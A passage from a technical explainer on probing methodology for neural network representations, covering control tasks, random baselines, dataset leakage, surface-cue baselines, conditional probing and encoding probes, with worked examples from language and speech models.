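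With 100 random copies, the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. For film-review sentiment, every layer clearly beat random guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random copies.

BERT's other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since, as the paper notes, much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added at a given layer, so a study should state which weights it randomised. In another experiment, on the geographic coordinates of place names in Pythia-160m, the same paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the top random layer. Using this baseline avoids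 crediting the trained layers with information that the embeddings already contain.

Testing on an untrained encoder shows how well the probe does on a different set of representations, but not how much the probe could memorise from the trained encoder's.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this directly. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. Count how often each tag occurs in the corpus.
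2. For each word type, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its random tag, in the training and test data alike, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the same representations and the new labels.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

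If x_i is the word type at position i and C(v) is the tag drawn for word type v, the control label is y_i = C(x_i). The network cannot have learned C during its own training, because the tags were drawn afterward. The probe can learn C only by identifying each word and storing its tag separately.

Take a vocabulary of four words and the sentences "the dogs run fast" and "the fast run":

| Word | Real tag in "the dogs run fast" | Real tag in "the fast run" | Control tag in both |
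|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | | determiner |
| run | verb | noun | adverb |
| fast | adverb | adjective | noun |

Suppose a probe only stores one tag per word. For the real task, it stores determiner, noun, verb and adverb, so it gets five of the seven tokens right (71%) and misses "fast" and "run" in the second sentence. On the control task it can get all seven right, because a word's tag never depends on context. Its selectivity is 71 − 100 = −29 points.

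At the other extreme, imagine a layer that encodes only the part of speech. A probe on this layer could tag every word correctly. It would do badly on the control task, because it could not distinguish between thousands of nouns that have different control tags. Its selectivity would therefore be high.

Words that are missing from the training data limit the control score. If the test set contains "the cats run fast" and "cats" is the only word missing from training, the probe can learn the control tags of the other three words but can only guess the tag of "cats". The ceiling on control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest. If 5% of the tokens are new and guesses are right a tenth of the time, the ceiling is 95 + 0.5 = 95.5%. The real task has no such ceiling, because context or a suffix can reveal the tag of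 a new word. New words alone can therefore produce a little selectivity.

The ceiling also means that control tasks don't combine well with a split that holds out word types. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, had this problem when they probed two Pythia models for word statistics, such as how common a token is. Training and test data shared no items, so nothing the control probes learned carried over, and their R² was below zero. Subtracting this negative score made the selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

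Some studies use the term "control task" for a different procedure. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image generators, shuffles the labels among individual examples. The probe should then score at chance on held-out data. Barez and colleagues likewise describe a control task as random labels on inputs. Shuffling by example is a good way to catch errors in the experiment, since a score well above chance would suggest that the labels had leaked. But it cannot measure how well a probe memorises words, because "run" could have a different random tag in each sentence, and storing one of those tags would not help on the test set.

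### The results for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers in each direction. ELMo is now of mainly historical interest, but the experiment still shows most clearly how little accuracy can reveal about a probe. These are the part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
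| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only a tenth of a point on the real tags, but by more than 21 points on the random tags. Its tiny advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. The linear probe also memorises, as it learned random tags for most of the words it was given.

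Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, was then the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it did not improve the MLP's selectivity. It is normally used to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A memorised control tag is just as correct in the test set as in training, so there may be no gap to narrow. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. Ten numbers are evidently enough for tagging, but they make it harder to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairings. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity with little loss of tagging accuracy, which agrees with Zhang and Bowman's results.

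The MLP's extra power also caused errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often chose the singular tag that the corpus uses. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined two signals, a plural ending and a proper name, into a category that the layer may not represent. But the MLP's additional distinctions were not all spurious, since it was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

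The MLP's 92.8% on the control task shows how much the probe can memorise, but the probe may well do something else on the real task. So we can't conclude that 92.8 of its 97.3 points there came from memory. Memorising one tag per word cannot produce 97% on the real tags. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table reached 89.9% on text from the same corpus, and the rest has to come from context, or from the spelling of new words, which ELMo also uses.

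Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on (for a subject, its verb). Because the answer is another word rather than a tag, the control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real edges and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The 16.7 in the paper's text is the figure with dropout.) An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7.

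The MLP's three extra points on real edges may therefore reflect either memorised patterns tied to particular words or grammatical information that a bilinear probe cannot use. Hewitt and Liang lean towards the second explanation, because MLPs tuned for higher selectivity kept some of their lead. Other researchers object to preferring selective probes at all and argue for using the most accurate probe available.

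### How selectivity changes a comparison between layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They also added a network that kept ELMo's trained word representations but replaced the LSTM layers with random ones.

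| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2. The probe was therefore worse at memorising words from layer 2, which is further from the input. Part of layer 1's lead in tagging may come from easier access to word identity, which helps predict a word's tag. Stanford NLP cautions that the result "does not confirm this hypothesis; it merely reopens the question".

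The comparison with the untrained network changes more. Layer 2's tagging accuracy is barely higher than the untrained network's with a linear probe and a tenth of a point lower with an MLP. Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that layer 2 encodes anything about parts of speech beyond what was in the word representations. But the linear probe's control score on the untrained network is 75.7%, ten points higher than on layer 2. Probes on layer 2 reach about the same tagging accuracy with poorer access to word identity, so something else in the layer must make up the difference. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the probe on the untrained network uses word identity for tagging.

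### Why selectivity is not a property of the probe alone

Control tasks are often said to isolate what the probe learns by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on trained and untrained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They used a linear probe, an MLP, and a method with no separate probe. In that method, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

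| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Untrained: real | Untrained: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The two checks give conflicting results for the prefix. On the untrained network, it barely beats the majority baseline of 12.6%, which suggests it learns very little by itself. On the trained network, it has the highest control score of the three, which suggests it memorises the most. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that the control score depends only on the probe. If that were true, the score would be about the same on both networks, but the MLP's score drops from 69.6% to 45.7%, because random tags are easier to learn when the representation makes each word easy to identify.

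(The figures for the untrained network are much lower than Zhang and Bowman's 93.8%. Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data, on a different kind of network and corpus, so the two baselines are not comparable. The linear probe also received only the last layer while the MLP received a mix of layers, which may account for some of the difference between them.)

Selectivity therefore describes a probe and a representation together. It can rise because a layer makes words harder to identify, even if the layer represents grammar no better. Barez and colleagues thus go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A study should report the real and control scores separately, not just their difference, and preferably do the same for an untrained encoder.

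Low selectivity is just as easy to misread. Wang and colleagues probed their Pythia models for the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and for the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Selectivity was negative throughout training because the random control labels were easier to learn. As in the four-word example, the control label depends only on the word, while distance and depth depend heavily on the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the models were probably developing usable information about both properties.

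For tagging and named entities, by contrast, the control scores in that study hardly changed during training, so the selectivity curve was nearly the accuracy curve shifted downwards. A control task adds little to a comparison unless some representations make memorising easier by identifying words better, as some of ELMo's layers do.

Control tasks are hard to design for names because a name can span several words, and it is unclear whether "Obama" should have the same random label as "Barack Obama". Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, found no obvious answer, so they used a different check for named entities than for parts of speech. They built a control task for parts of speech in six languages, and selectivity was positive at every layer for all of them except Igbo. For named entities, they subtracted the score of a randomly reinitialised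 copy of each model, and the trained models scored higher in all six languages. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling single tokens and using only tokens that belong to a name.

The random labels also have to be tied to the feature the experimenter worries the probe could use as a shortcut, which isn't always the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions. Some positions have a higher success rate than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives every position a fixed random label. A second, stricter control shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its individual state. All 50 probes at the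 main layers beat the stricter control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

### A control task for voices

The same idea applies to speech, with speakers in place of word types. In an invented example, a linear probe predicts gender from a layer of a speech recogniser. The data contain ten recordings from each of 40 speakers, half of them women. For the control task, the experimenter tosses a coin for each speaker and labels all ten of that speaker's recordings 0 or 1 according to the result. The coin toss is unrelated to the speaker's voice, so the probe can learn the label only by recognising the speaker.

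| Split | Gender | Random label | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speakers in training and test | 99% | 94% | 5 |
| Different speakers in training and test | 96% | 50% | 46 |

In the first row, seven recordings of each speaker are in the training set and three are in the test set, so the probe can learn that speaker 14 has label 1 and recognise speaker 14 in the test. The 94% means that the 99% for gender might also come from recognising individual voices.

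In the second row, 30 speakers are in the training set and the other ten are in the test set. The probe has never seen a label for any of the ten, so on the control task it can do no better than chance on average. Gender accuracy stays high because what the probe learned about male and female voices applies to new speakers. Selectivity jumps from 5 to 46 because the split makes memorising speakers useless, not because the layer or the probe has improved. Selectivity is now just gender accuracy minus chance, and the evidence about gender is the 96% accuracy.

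One round of coin tosses is not enough in either case. With ten test speakers and a probe that gives the same answer for every recording of a speaker, the control score varies like the share of heads in ten tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A single run could easily give 30% or 70%. The experimenter should repeat the tosses many times and average the scores.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on real voice recordings in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. Their classifiers predicted Parkinson's disease directly from features of smartphone recordings, not from a neural network's layers, but the problem is the same. They shuffled the diagnoses among participants, gave all of each participant's recordings that person's new diagnosis, and put recordings from every participant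 in both the training and test sets. They repeated this 1,000 times.

With 22 participants, the classifiers predicted the shuffled diagnoses with an average AUROC of about 0.95, where chance is 0.5. The score for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so a classifier that seemed excellent at detecting Parkinson's disease was mostly recognising individual participants. The shuffled scores were lower with 42 and 240 participants, because individuals are harder to recognise in a larger group. Splitting the data by participant removes the problem, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend it for all diagnostic applications.

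A more direct test is to train a classifier to identify the participant. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with movement recordings, and its classifiers were right every time. This shows that a diagnostic classifier could use identity as a shortcut, but doesn't prove that it does.

This kind of control task is not useful for speaker identification. A speaker's name is already an arbitrary label for a voice, so shuffling names among speakers produces an equally difficult task, and selectivity would be about zero however well the layer separated voices. Running the probe on an untrained encoder is a better check.

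## Checking whether the data give the answer away

Untrained encoders and control tasks show how well a probe can do without the network's training or without the real labels, but not what made the real labels easy to predict. Three faults are common in the data, and each needs a different remedy.

The test set may repeat items from the training set, so that a probe can answer from memory.

The wording, length or format of the input may correlate with the label in one dataset but not elsewhere. Such features are called surface cues. For example, if all the harmful requests in a dataset begin with "How to" and none of the harmless ones do, a probe can separate them by the first two words.

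The layer may also represent another property that usually correlates with the one under study, as word identity does with part of speech. This correlation holds in all ordinary text, so collecting more varied data doesn't remove it.

### Test items repeated from training

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) looked for repeated items in 17 datasets covering ten tasks. Under their exact-memorisation rule, a test item counts as solved if the same word or span occurs in the training data with only one label. For example, "Google" counts if it is always labelled as an organisation there, but not if the training data also contain Google the search engine, which has a different label.

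The rule solves 97.11% of the test items for Penn Treebank tags, 86.87% for entities in CoNLL-2003 (a corpus of news stories) and 70.53% for entities in OntoNotes, a larger mixed corpus. It solves far fewer when the label depends on two spans; for example, it solves 36.55% for coreference in OntoNotes. The CoNLL figure covers every word, so much of it comes from words like "the", which are never names.

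The 97.11% figure for Penn Treebank tags looks too high for the rule as described. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table should correctly tag nearly every word that the rule does, plus many words with several tags, yet it reached only 89.9% on text from the same corpus. The 97.11% may instead be the share of test words that occur in training with the right tag at least once.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then trained linear and MLP probes on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, and on untrained copies of both. They scored each probe on the full test set and again without the items that the rule solves. These are the results for the linear probe on BERT, with the scores before filtering worked out from the percentage drops in the paper:

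| Dataset | BERT, all items | Untrained, all items | BERT, filtered | Untrained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank tags | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.33 | 24.79 |
| CoNLL-2003 entities | 96.8 | 82.8 | 87.96 | 54.26 |
| OntoNotes entities | 92.9 | 50.7 | 87.95 | 35.83 |

On OntoNotes entities, BERT leads the untrained encoder by 52 points after filtering, up from 42 before, so the repeated names hid only a small part of the difference. The scores on the removed items, calculated from the figures above, are about 95% for BERT and 57% for the untrained encoder. Memorising one label per name would have been enough to get all of these items right, yet the probe on the untrained encoder got more than two in five wrong, so it was apparently bad at memorising too. Filtering matters more on CoNLL, where BERT's lead grows from 14 points to 34.

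Part of this growth is built into the filter, because it removes the items that a memorising probe gets right. Suppose the rule solves 80 of 100 test items. One probe gets all 80 right by memory and 5 of the other 20, while a second probe gets 85% of each group right. Both score 85% on the full set, but on the filtered set they score 25% and 85%. The difference is real, but it describes only the 20 hard items. For Penn Treebank tags, the filtered set contains less than 3% of the test items, or about 1,600 words. A study that filters its test set should therefore also report the full score and the number of items left.

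A high score on new names also doesn't show that BERT used the sentence around them. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, so its embeddings may already distinguish names of people from names of places, even for names the probe has never seen. Running the probe on BERT's input embeddings, with the same filtered items, would show how much of the score is possible without context.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that faults in the datasets largely explain why trained and untrained encoders had often scored alike, and that more elaborate probes based on description length may be unnecessary. Their CoNLL results support the first claim fairly well, but their OntoNotes entity results do not, because the two encoders' scores were already far apart before filtering. On a small dataset of difficult pronouns, where the rule solves only 29% of the items, a linear probe scored about 50% on both encoders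 after filtering, so filtering revealed no advantage for BERT.

### Surface cues in probes for harmful requests

Several research groups have proposed using probes, which take little compute, to detect harmful requests to language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined these detectors on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained a support vector machine, which in its basic form is a linear classifier, on the last layer's representation of each request's final token. When the training and test requests came from the same datasets, its accuracy was above 98%.

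They then tested the probes on new datasets. The probes below were trained on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and BeaverTailsEval, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

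Each new dataset contains only one class, so the 13.0% accuracy on HarmBench means the probe called 87% of the harmful requests harmless. Averaging that 13.0% with the 85.6% on Dolly gives a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing. The probe might still have given harmful requests slightly higher scores than harmless ones, with most of both below its threshold. An AUROC computed over Dolly and HarmBench together would show whether it did.

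Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short sequences of words, on the familiar datasets. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Since counting words does nearly as well, a score of 98% on these datasets is weak evidence that the probe detects harm. This doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words.

Two further experiments tested that more directly. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. In the second, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer shared the originals' form, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were evidently responding largely to phrasing. They also raised false alarms on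 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues argue that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because logistic regression and an MLP failed in the same way. But all of these classifiers were trained on data in which phrasing and harm went together, so nothing in training rewarded them for telling the two apart. Adding harmless "How to" requests to the training data would test the method more fairly. The models themselves classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly when asked directly whether they were harmful, so they can make the distinction, although they may do so only when asked.

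### A text-only baseline within one family of examples

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and asked whether its decision can already be decoded before the reasoning starts.

In Mendi and Bent's dataset, the examples where the assistant should speak came from specially constructed scenarios, while many of the examples where it should stay silent came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could therefore score well by recognising which source a conversation came from. To prevent this, they trained and tested probes within one family of examples at a time, where topic and wording are much more alike. They also trained a classifier on weighted word counts from the text alone.

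| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Representation before the reasoning | 0.664 ± 0.034 |
| Representation after the reasoning | 0.976 ± 0.045 |

Before the reasoning, the probe beats the text-only classifier by 0.033, which is less than the spread of either score. If the probe's score had been compared with chance (0.5) instead, it would have looked like modest evidence of an early decision. In a version of the model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, however, the probe scored 0.997 at the same position, while the text-only classifier scored 0.621.

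The 0.976 result needs a different baseline because the model has already written its reasoning by that point. The reasoning may state the decision almost outright, and the layer can carry traces of those words. A text-only classifier for this position should therefore receive the reasoning as well as the conversation. Mendi and Bent likewise note that their probes for the model's stated reasons may simply recover the text it has just produced.

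### Always fit the best surface classifier

A layer computes its representation from the input, so it may preserve any of the input's surface features. If a classifier can predict the label from surface features alone, a probe may be able to as well, whether or not the layer represents the property under study. A probe that scores no higher than this classifier is therefore no evidence that the layer represents anything more than surface features. A probe that scores higher has used information that the surface classifier did not, but if the surface classifier was badly fitted, that information may be another surface feature.

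As a general rule, researchers should therefore fit the best classifier they can on surface features alone for every probe, using the same split and metric, and report its score next to the probe's. Surface features include word and character sequences, length and punctuation for text, and pitch, loudness and background noise for speech. Shen and colleagues, for example, tried to identify speakers from 25 acoustic measurements of a very short stretch of sound. A linear classifier was right 6.1% of the time, so simple acoustics of that moment cannot explain the much higher scores of their wav2vec2 probes. A stronger surface classifier would use measurements from the whole recording, since wav2vec2's layers can draw on all of it.

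Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the surface classifier's score the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The distance between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to four well-known claims about language models and similar networks, using only simple descriptions of the input for the floor:

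| Property | Measure | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| User's age, gender, education or status | accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth of statements, new type of statement | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Othello board, as black or white | accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, as mine or theirs | accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |

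For New York, the place names often contain a borough or a street number, and the probes do about as well as a classifier given only the characters in the names. For places around the world, the character-only classifier scores higher than it does for New York, at 0.61, but the published probes close well over half of the gap between that score and a perfect one. The original claim that Llama-2 represents geography is therefore much better supported for the world than for New York.

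For user attributes, the people in the conversations were role-played, and the text was written to reveal who they were. The baseline from the text alone is so high that the dataset can't be used to test whether the model represents its user.

The truth probes were trained on comparisons of numbers, where the wording alone predicts the label with an accuracy of at least 0.97. On the Spanish–English translations used for testing, those wording cues do no better than chance, but the probes still reach 0.97. Unlike the probes in the experiments on harmful requests, these kept working when the surface cues no longer helped.

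The Othello probes test a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which discs change colour. The baseline predicts each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring later changes. A linear probe that labels discs as black or white does worse than this baseline. One that labels them by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is does far better than the baseline, so the network must be keeping track of the changes.

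The ceiling matters when comparing scores across datasets. In one of Garg's experiments, small transformers estimated an average effect from several simulated studies, and a probe predicted how precise the combined evidence was. When the simulated data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative, not because the representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom recovered (U) was 0.78 before and 0.82 after. For most real datasets, nobody knows the ceiling. Garg sets it to 1 for the published probes, which can make U too low.

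Adding features to a surface classifier can make it less accurate. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training by testing whether a probe could separate suspect questions from unseen ones better than a surface classifier could. In simulations with no real effect, enlarging the surface feature set from 96 numbers to 1,200 lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570, because it had too few examples to fit so many features. The probe then seemed to have an advantage, and the false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.99. To avoid this, an experimenter can fit surface classifiers of several sizes, tune each as carefully as the probe, and choose the one that performs best on validation data.

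### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline score from the probe's score works badly when the layer and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. Suppose 90 of 100 words have only one possible tag, and a layer encodes only the tags of the ten ambiguous words. A probe on the word embeddings, the baseline, gets the 90 right and guesses half of the rest correctly, scoring 95. A probe on the layer gets the ten right and guesses perhaps 18 of the others correctly, scoring 28. The difference is −67, even though the layer contains the information that the embeddings lack.

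Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. If B is the word embedding and h is the layer's representation, the procedure is:

1. Train one probe on B and h joined into a single list of numbers.
2. Train a second probe on B joined to a list of zeros of the same length as h.
3. Subtract the second probe's score from the first's.

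In the example, the first probe scores 100 and the second 95, so the layer adds 5 points. This difference does not shrink if the layer lacks information that the embeddings already supply.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the gain in bits instead of accuracy. For a family of probes V, such as all linear probes, they define H_V(Y | B) as the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach when it predicts the label Y from B. The information that the layer adds is then

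I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

They used this to settle a question that the control tasks on ELMo had left open, namely whether the first layer's lead on parts of speech came from easier access to word identity. The table compares plain subtraction with conditional probing, in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
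|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For parts of speech, conditioning shrinks the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01, so much of that lead came from information already in the word embeddings. For named entities, conditioning changes almost nothing.

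In RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available in the embeddings fades, while the information the network adds stays usable much deeper. Tagging accuracy measured layer by layer mixes the two, so a decline near the top may mean only that the layers are discarding word identity.

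Conditional probing controls only for what the experimenter puts into B. If the probe relies on some other correlated property, such as the word's position in the sentence, the gain will include its effect. The result also depends on the probe family. A linear probe adds the contributions of B and h, so it can miss information that helps only when the two interact. With little training data, the extra inputs can make the first probe overfit and the gain look too small.

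The gain also depends on how much improvement was possible, as Garg found in the simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the possible improvement for the same linear probes fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

### Subtracting a known factor by regression

Another approach removes the correlated property from the representation before probing. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, applied it to wav2vec2 and HuBERT, a similar speech network. A linear probe can identify the spoken word from a single frame with somewhat more than 90% accuracy in the best layers. But a word is a sequence of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, so a probe could identify the word even if the networks represent only the sounds.

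The procedure has three steps:

1. Scale each number in the representations to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a frame's representation from its phoneme label. Since the label is the only input, the prediction is close to the average representation of all frames with that phoneme.
3. Subtract the prediction from the real representation and train the word probe on what remains.

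If frames of "k" average (2, 1) on two of the numbers, subtracting that average from a "k" frame with (2.5, 0.4) leaves a remainder of (0.5, −0.6). After the same subtraction for every phoneme, each phoneme's frames average (0, 0), so a linear probe should have difficulty telling phonemes apart.

Huo and Dunbar repeated this with pairs and triples of neighbouring phonemes. Removing single phonemes left the pattern of word accuracy across layers largely unchanged, but removing triples lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. In layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec2, accuracy for words of three to six phonemes also fell but stayed well above the 50.3% expected from guessing the most common word for each triple. These layers therefore contain information about the word that goes beyond the sounds immediately around the frame.

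That information may still be about sound. A longer stretch of phonemes would identify most words, and Huo and Dunbar accept that the networks might combine sounds over such a stretch without representing words as units. There would have been too few examples of each longer sequence to fit the regression reliably, so they did not remove those sequences.

Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four, but they don't say how they assigned frames to the folds. If neighbouring frames of the same spoken word fell into different folds, the word accuracies would be too high both before and after the subtraction.

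Subtraction can also fail to remove the property, so the study used a phoneme probe to check whether it had. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be correct for 11.6% of frames.

| Representation | Original | After subtraction | After subtraction, without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, last convolutional layer | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| wav2vec2, layer 7 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
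| wav2vec2, layer 12 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

In the middle layers, phoneme accuracy drops sharply but stays above the baseline. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, which comes before the transformer layers, the subtraction makes phonemes easier for the probe to identify. Without the scaling step, the same happens in layer 12 of wav2vec2, where the probe identifies phonemes almost perfectly.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the representations of different phonemes vary in different ways, which a probe can still exploit after each phoneme's average has been subtracted. The subtraction may also leak the answer, because it uses the correct label of every frame, including the test frames, to decide what to subtract. If the estimated average for "k" is slightly wrong, all frames of "k" shift by the same error, which a probe can learn to detect.

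The estimates were somewhat off because Huo and Dunbar left single-phoneme words, such as "a", out of the regression to avoid subtracting words along with sounds. When they included the frames from these words, phoneme accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both networks. Anyone who uses the method needs to run this check at every layer. A low score shows only that linear probes can't identify the phonemes well.

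### Predicting the representation from labelled features

Shen and colleagues use the term decoding probe for the usual kind, which predicts a property from the representation. Their encoding probe instead predicts the representation from labelled features of the input, a design that neuroscientists have long used to predict brain activity.

Decoding probes cannot show which of two properties matters more in a layer. On the untuned wav2vec2, the speaker probe reached a balanced accuracy of 94.5% at layer 12, its best, and the phone probe reached 70.3% at layer 9, its best. These scores do not show that wav2vec2 represents speakers more strongly than speech sounds, because the two tasks differ in number of classes, baseline and difficulty. Adjusting for the baselines would not make the scores comparable. A classifier needs only some direction in which the classes are well separated, and that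 direction may account for a tiny part of the differences between representations.

The encoding probe puts all the properties on one scale. For each frame, Shen and colleagues collected five sets of features:

- acoustics, such as pitch and loudness
- phonetics, the probability of each speech sound
- speaker identity
- syntax, including the part of speech and the word's position in the sentence
- lexicon, a context-free embedding of the word.

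A linear regression then predicts all 768 numbers of the representation from these features. Its error on held-out frames is the unexplained variance,

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

where SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. To find out what one set of features contributes, Shen and colleagues remove it, fit the regression again and measure how much UV rises. This is called feature ablation. If UV is 0.40 with all the features, 0.43 without the speaker and 0.55 without phonetics, then the speaker contributes 0.03 beyond the other features and phonetics contributes 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

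At every layer of the untuned wav2vec2, removing acoustics or phonetics raises UV more than removing the speaker does. This is the opposite of what one might have inferred from the 94.5% and 70.3%. In the version tuned for speech recognition, the speaker contributes even less, and very little in the top layers, although speakers can still be decoded there.

Shen and colleagues also tuned a version to identify speakers, and there the pattern reverses. In its upper layers, UV is close to 1 without the speaker features, while removing acoustics or phonetics makes almost no difference. A decoding probe can still recognise phones from the top layers. So in both tuned versions, information the task doesn't need remains decodable but takes up little of the representation.

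The encoding probe can also test whether a score for grammar comes only from word identity. In BERT and both the untuned and recognition-tuned wav2vec2, removing the syntactic features raises UV even when the word embeddings remain, so the embeddings do not account for everything the syntactic features explain. Removing the word embeddings raises UV more. But the syntactic features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, which a network could represent without any grammar. Removing only the part of speech and grammatical relation would give a clearer answer.

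Comparisons between sets of features need care because larger sets can explain more. The word embeddings have 100 numbers, while the acoustic set has 25. Shen and colleagues found that compressing the embeddings to 25 numbers reduced their contribution to wav2vec2 to about 57% of its original size, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to 29%. It is safer to compare the same features across networks, as in the finding that tuning for speech recognition reduces the speaker's share.

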